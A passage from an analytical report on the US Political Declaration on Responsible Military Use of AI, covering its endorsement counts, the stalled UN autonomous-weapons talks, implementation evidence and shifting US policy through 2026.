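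The disagreement had practical consequences in September 2026. A proposed UN framework would have required humans to review targets selected by AI, but the United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop the requirement, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Jenkins had left office almost two years earlier, but the Declaration she launched has no such requirement either.

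### The anti-satellite precedent

Jenkins thought the US commitment on anti-satellite missile tests was a norm that was already working. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired from the ground or the air to destroy satellites. The United States invited other governments to make the same commitment, and that December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting it by 155 votes to 9. Jenkins presents the Declaration as the same method applied to AI: the United States commits itself first, then persuades others, and the commitment gradually becomes what everyone expects.

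The vote makes the norm look stronger than it was. Jenkins said at Aspen that 155 countries had "signed on", but they had voted for a resolution, which is not the same as making the pledge. Her written Senate testimony, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (Jenkins, 2024), says that 37 countries besides the United States had made the pledge, fewer than a quarter of the number that voted in favour.

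Outsiders can also detect violations of the anti-satellite pledge much more easily than violations of the Declaration. A destructive test leaves debris in orbit that other countries can track, so a government that breaks its pledge will almost certainly be found out. Most of the Declaration's measures are about legal reviews, training and record-keeping inside a defence ministry, and a government could neglect all of them for years without anyone abroad noticing. The pledge is also much clearer, since a government either destroys a satellite in a test or it doesn't, whereas officials can argue indefinitely about whether an AI system's testing was "appropriate".

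The comparison works better as an account of how to gather support than as evidence that governments will comply. And the United States did not stay at the front for long. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, an even wider margin than for the satellite resolution. Bruun and colleagues list the United States among the five, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. (The resolution arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva; it was not a vote on the Declaration.)

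### The Secretary-General's deadline

In July 2023, the month of the Aspen panel, António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. He wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. (ABC News describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which is a more modest goal. States missed that one too.)

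*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final week in Geneva in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft contained "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Treaty supporters then made repeated concessions, and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text only proposed to negotiate "an instrument", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and an hour and a half later the text contained neither.

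Jenkins's supporters can fairly point out that the Declaration was in place within a year, while more than a decade of talks has produced no treaty. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, sounded rather like Jenkins when he told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but he saw that speed as a reason to begin the negotiations that Brazil and six other countries had proposed.

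Løvold holds the United States responsible for the blocking along with Russia, although his account of the last night is mostly about Russian objections. A government that opposes a treaty can't credibly cite the lack of one as independent evidence that norms are the realistic choice. American policy hardened after Jenkins left. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons under Biden, then voted against the 2025 one under Trump. But it already opposed a binding agreement before either vote.

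Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and negotiate without the countries that object, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably start without the armies that matter most, though many other countries might still find it worth having, as they did the mine ban.

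### From New York to Seoul

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2023, Jenkins described the Declaration in gentle terms, as a set of principles that countries "should consider and keep in mind" when they use AI in the military. Her remarks were quoted in *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. She expected a norm to become more real as more countries adopted it, so she said that even countries without nuclear weapons should accept the principle of human involvement in nuclear decisions. On this view, the number of endorsements is itself a measure of success, which helps explain why she kept citing it.

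Jenkins cited the Declaration to Congress twice in 2024. Her February written testimony for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *AUKUS Implementation and Challenges to International Security and Arms Control* (Jenkins, 2024), mentioned it in a single clause, with a count of 52 states, in a list of achievements that also included the anti-satellite resolution. Her longer passage on emerging technology focused instead on preventing misuse by countries such as China and protecting American supply chains and intellectual property. She also said that existing tools, including treaties, had to adapt to the speed of the technology.

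Her written testimony to the Senate that May was closer to the 2023 essay. Jenkins repeated that arms control was "more than just legally binding agreements", and she again described the Declaration, which 55 states had endorsed by then, as applying the approach to anti-satellite tests to AI. She did not repeat the warning about locking in the wrong rules or the argument that AI lacks fingerprints. She now presented the nuclear commitment as one of the measures that Washington was urging on the five recognised nuclear powers, and she called on Russia and China to join the United States, Britain and France in it.

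The senators' opening statements at that hearing, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2025), were about nuclear weapons and did not mention AI, but they show the two kinds of audience she had at home. Ben Cardin, the Democratic chairman, thought that where binding agreements were out of reach, the United States should seek "political understandings", which satellites could verify. Satellites are not much use for checking software, however. James Risch, the senior Republican, accused the administration of "blind faith in arms control" and said that Russia and China were willing to cheat on treaties. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to trust them to keep a nonbinding promise.

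In September 2024 Jenkins led the American delegation to the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. The State Department (2024) said she would discuss the opportunities and risks of military AI with South Korea and other partners, and it described the summit as a place to advance discussions on the Declaration. The Dutch and the South Koreans had created these summits for their own process, but the State Department also saw them as a chance to win support for the American text.

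## Which states endorsed the Declaration and what followed

Jenkins counted each new endorsement as progress, but a government only has to publicly associate itself with the text to join. The Declaration requires no ratification or inspection, and a government that endorses it and then does nothing faces no penalty.

### How the count grew

At first, only the United States backed the Declaration. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, thought the Declaration fell short here because its stated aim was international consensus. He advised Washington to start with NATO and close allies such as Australia and Japan, which is roughly what happened.

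Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* puts the group at 31 and Steene and Jenks at 32, and both are right, because only the second figure includes the United States. The same goes for the 45 and 46 that appear in accounts of 13 November, when the State Department launched the Declaration's implementation. (A Defense Department article from that month, on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, gives 47.)

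Every figure in the table includes the United States. The figure of 54 comes from *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin on the first meeting of endorsing states. The last figure comes from Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

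| Date | Endorsing states | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | 1 | The United States alone |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Harris, in Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | U.S. Department of State |
| February and 8 March 2024 | 52 | Jenkins, in testimony and a speech |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | A State Department official, in Breaking Defense |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin |
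| May 2024 | 55 | Jenkins, in testimony |
| 29 October 2024 | "Almost 60" | Hicks, in DefenseScoop |

Most of the growth in endorsements came in two weeks of November 2023. After that, the total rose by about one state a month. Hicks's "almost 60" seems to be the last count a senior American official gave in public.

The last dated official announcement to list every endorser came from the U.S. Department of State on 13 November 2023 and named 46 states. The names of later endorsers are spread across news reports and governments' own statements. DefenseScoop identified several of them from archived web pages.

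### Who is on the list and who isn't

Of the 46 endorsers on the November 2023 list, 36 are European, if Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia are counted as European. The others are the United States and Canada, four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco) and four from Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). No Latin American or South Asian country is on the list. Kosovo is on it, although it is not a member of the United Nations.

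At the time, all of NATO's 31 members except Norway and Poland had endorsed the Declaration. Poland must have joined later, since the European Union's 2025 *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239* states that every EU country has signed.

By March 2024 the new endorsers included Bahrain, New Zealand, Ukraine and the Dominican Republic, and by that October they also included Panama, Ethiopia and Israel. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that this was "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". That is a fair description of the newcomers, but NATO members still made up more than half of the endorsing states at the time of the remark.

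The states that have endorsed the Declaration include the United States, Britain and France, which all have nuclear weapons, and several countries that are strong in AI. But of the countries with the world's five largest armed forces by most counts (China, India, the United States, North Korea and Russia), only the United States has endorsed it. Breaking Defense also noted that Iran and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries were missing, and TheBlaze noted that Brazil and Saudi Arabia were too.

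China has never endorsed the Declaration. Wang called the country "notably absent" in the South China Morning Post in November 2023. Claims on web pages that China endorsed it come from confusing the Declaration with the Call to Action.

Ukraine and Israel, two of the later endorsers, matter more than their size suggests because they have used military AI in major wars. Ukraine joined between November 2023 and March 2024. Israel had not joined when the endorsing states prepared to meet that March, but did so by late October. In its reply to a UN request for views in 2025, Israel confirmed that it had "recently endorsed" the text. Breaking Defense had earlier named Gospel, an Israeli AI system that helps designate targets for strikes, as an example of what the Declaration covers.

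### The meeting in Maryland

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, behind closed doors at the University of Maryland. The State Department had expected a little over 100 people from at least 42 endorsing states. According to Akin, 161 people from 60 countries came. Only 54 states had endorsed the Declaration by then, so at least six of the countries that attended had not.

The agenda covered every military use of AI, from unmanned weapons and chatbots to maintenance and personnel management. Delegates were to compare practices and look at models such as the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide. The senior official told Breaking Defense that the United States wanted this to be the first of an indefinite series of annual meetings, with other endorsing states as hosts. Between meetings, smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames. They would report back to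 the full meeting, where delegates would draw lessons and set the next year's agenda.

The delegates planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. Austria also sponsors the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, so at least one leading advocate of new rules evidently saw no contradiction in helping to run the American project.

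The working groups' progress is unclear. According to an undated description, a UN side event was to cover how endorsing states are "putting principles into action" through expert exchanges and help for less experienced governments, but the description includes no results. In 2025 Israel was still looking forward to "future meetings of this initiative". There is no public sign that a second annual meeting took place.

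### Evidence of implementation

There is almost no public evidence that any military changed its practice because of the Declaration. No endorsing state appears to have published a full report on how it implements the ten measures, although all promised to release some information. Some may well have implemented the measures without publicising it, since weapons testing and legal advice are usually confidential.

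The most concrete effect an American official described was modest. The official told Breaking Defense that preparing for the Maryland meeting forced governments to work out which of their agencies dealt with military AI and whom to send. That may have been a real step for a small defence ministry, because someone was now responsible for the issue. Hicks said that allies and partners were using the Pentagon's guidelines and toolkits, but she didn't say which ones were doing so or whether they had started because of the Declaration.

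The UN's request for views gave governments an easy occasion to report progress. United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) prints the replies of 31 member states, among them Israel and Ukraine. The United States is not one of the 31. (The UN put replies that arrived after 11 April 2025 on its website instead.)

In its reply, Israel lists measures that states should take. Several follow the Declaration nearly word for word, including those on legal reviews, senior oversight and appropriate care. The list omits testing, training, audits and safeguards against failure, but Israel presents it as covering only some of the principles that states share, so the omissions don't mean that Israel rejects the rest. Israel doesn't describe how its military reviews or tests a system like Gospel.

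Ukraine lists the Declaration among several international texts it supports. It warns that rushing immature AI into weapons, especially AI that is bad at identifying targets, could lead to more civilian casualties. The Declaration's measures on testing and defined uses are meant to reduce this risk, but Ukraine discusses it as a general danger to peace and security, without presenting it as something its own forces have procedures for.

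Some governments probably had other reasons to sign. Paul Robards, a data official in the Australian defence department, told DefenseScoop that signing was part of "building trust with our partners and allies". Australia gets that benefit as soon as it signs, whatever its armed forces do afterwards.

### What analysts made of the endorsements

Depp was pleased that more than 50 countries had endorsed the Declaration by March 2024. Some had no defence treaty with the United States, which he took as a sign of real outreach. He saw the Declaration as the blueprint for a growing consensus, but he wanted the United States to recruit more of its most important military allies and to reach agreement on the nuclear commitment dropped from the text. A year earlier, he had argued that a framework with broad support could become the basis of a treaty.

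Charlie Dunlap, a retired major general who had been one of the US Air Force's most senior lawyers, objected to the Declaration. He didn't want the United States to accept limits that international law does not require and that might "hobble the ability of commanders" to exploit AI. Depp replied that armed forces need the Declaration's practices anyway, because a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is no use to them.

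That answers Dunlap well, but it also makes it harder to show that the endorsements change behaviour. If a competent army would test its systems anyway, its government's endorsement adds little. The Declaration would then be most useful to armies that are only starting to buy AI. The State Department seems to have thought so too, since its official told Breaking Defense that the exchanges would help less wealthy countries "get ahead of the issue" before they invested. If so, Malawi's endorsement could make more practical difference than Britain's.

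Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told TheBlaze that the endorsing states were "basically a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations" and that the Maryland meeting was about sharing information, not making policy. The countries whose military AI worried him most did not attend. He is right that the Declaration does nothing to restrain China or Russia, but it might still prevent accidents among the countries that endorsed it. Montgomery also called it commendable that the State Department was continuing the discussions.

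### Washington since January 2025

Depp had also warned that the Declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. The Trump administration doesn't seem to have withdrawn or publicly reaffirmed the American endorsement. It has no need to withdraw, because it can stop organising meetings and recruiting new members.

The administration's general attitude to such projects is clearer. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist policy. It cites the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says that too many international efforts on AI have promoted "burdensome" regulation or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". The plan's international goals are to counter Chinese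 influence in international bodies and to get allies to use American AI and adopt American export controls.

The United States kept some of its older arguments. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), which American diplomats prepared for the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, predicts that secure and robust AI will reduce unintentional harm in war and increase confidence in arms control agreements. Jenkins had also hoped that AI would increase this confidence.

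The votes that followed were a sharper break. On 6 November the committee approved two resolutions on the risks of military AI, with Russia and the United States in notable opposition, as Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported. On 1 December the full General Assembly voted on three relevant texts, and the United States opposed all of them:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
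|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI and international security | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Human control of nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The Dutch and South Korean proposal is the most relevant of these to the Declaration because it deals with the same broad subject. At least 37 of the 46 governments that had endorsed the Declaration by 13 November 2023 sponsored it, according to the lists in Bruun and colleagues. The United States therefore voted against a proposal sponsored by most of the coalition it had put together two years earlier.

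The endorsing states were less united on autonomous weapons. Poland and Türkiye abstained on the resolution, as did China. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording probably all helped turn the United States and Israel against it.

According to the United Nations, the nuclear resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, so they presumably objected to something else in the resolution. Their votes show that governments which accept the principle of human control may still refuse to let the General Assembly specify what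 it requires.

At home, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls accountability "a central pillar" and says commanders and agency heads are responsible for meeting their legal obligations. This is close to the Declaration's idea of a responsible chain of command, but American forces had that idea long before the Declaration, so the similarity is not evidence that the Declaration influenced the memorandum.

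### From Seoul to A Coruña

At the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action, as did every EU member and Ukraine.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, after it was postponed from September 2025. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), is no more binding than the earlier ones. It recognises that governments need a better shared understanding of risks such as miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation, and it describes the summits as a place to develop ideas that support other initiatives. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, according to the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. The United States and China both declined. The text also takes note of the military AI resolution that the United States had voted against two months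 earlier, which probably made it harder for the United States to sign.

The lack of US and Chinese endorsements only partly explains why the total fell from about 60 at Seoul to 35 in Spain. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall to governments no longer knowing where they stood with Washington and, to a lesser extent, Beijing. Such governments hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul. Michael Horowitz worked on this policy at the Pentagon under Biden, so he is not a detached observer, but the numbers support the broad point.

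Horowitz and Kahn mention the Declaration only in passing, suggesting that the summits could absorb some of the practical help for other armed forces "previously done" under it. Their wording implies that by early 2026 this work had stopped or at least shrunk. They want middle powers to take it over without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part. The summit hosts (the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain) have all endorsed the Declaration, so they could run workshops based on measures they have already accepted.
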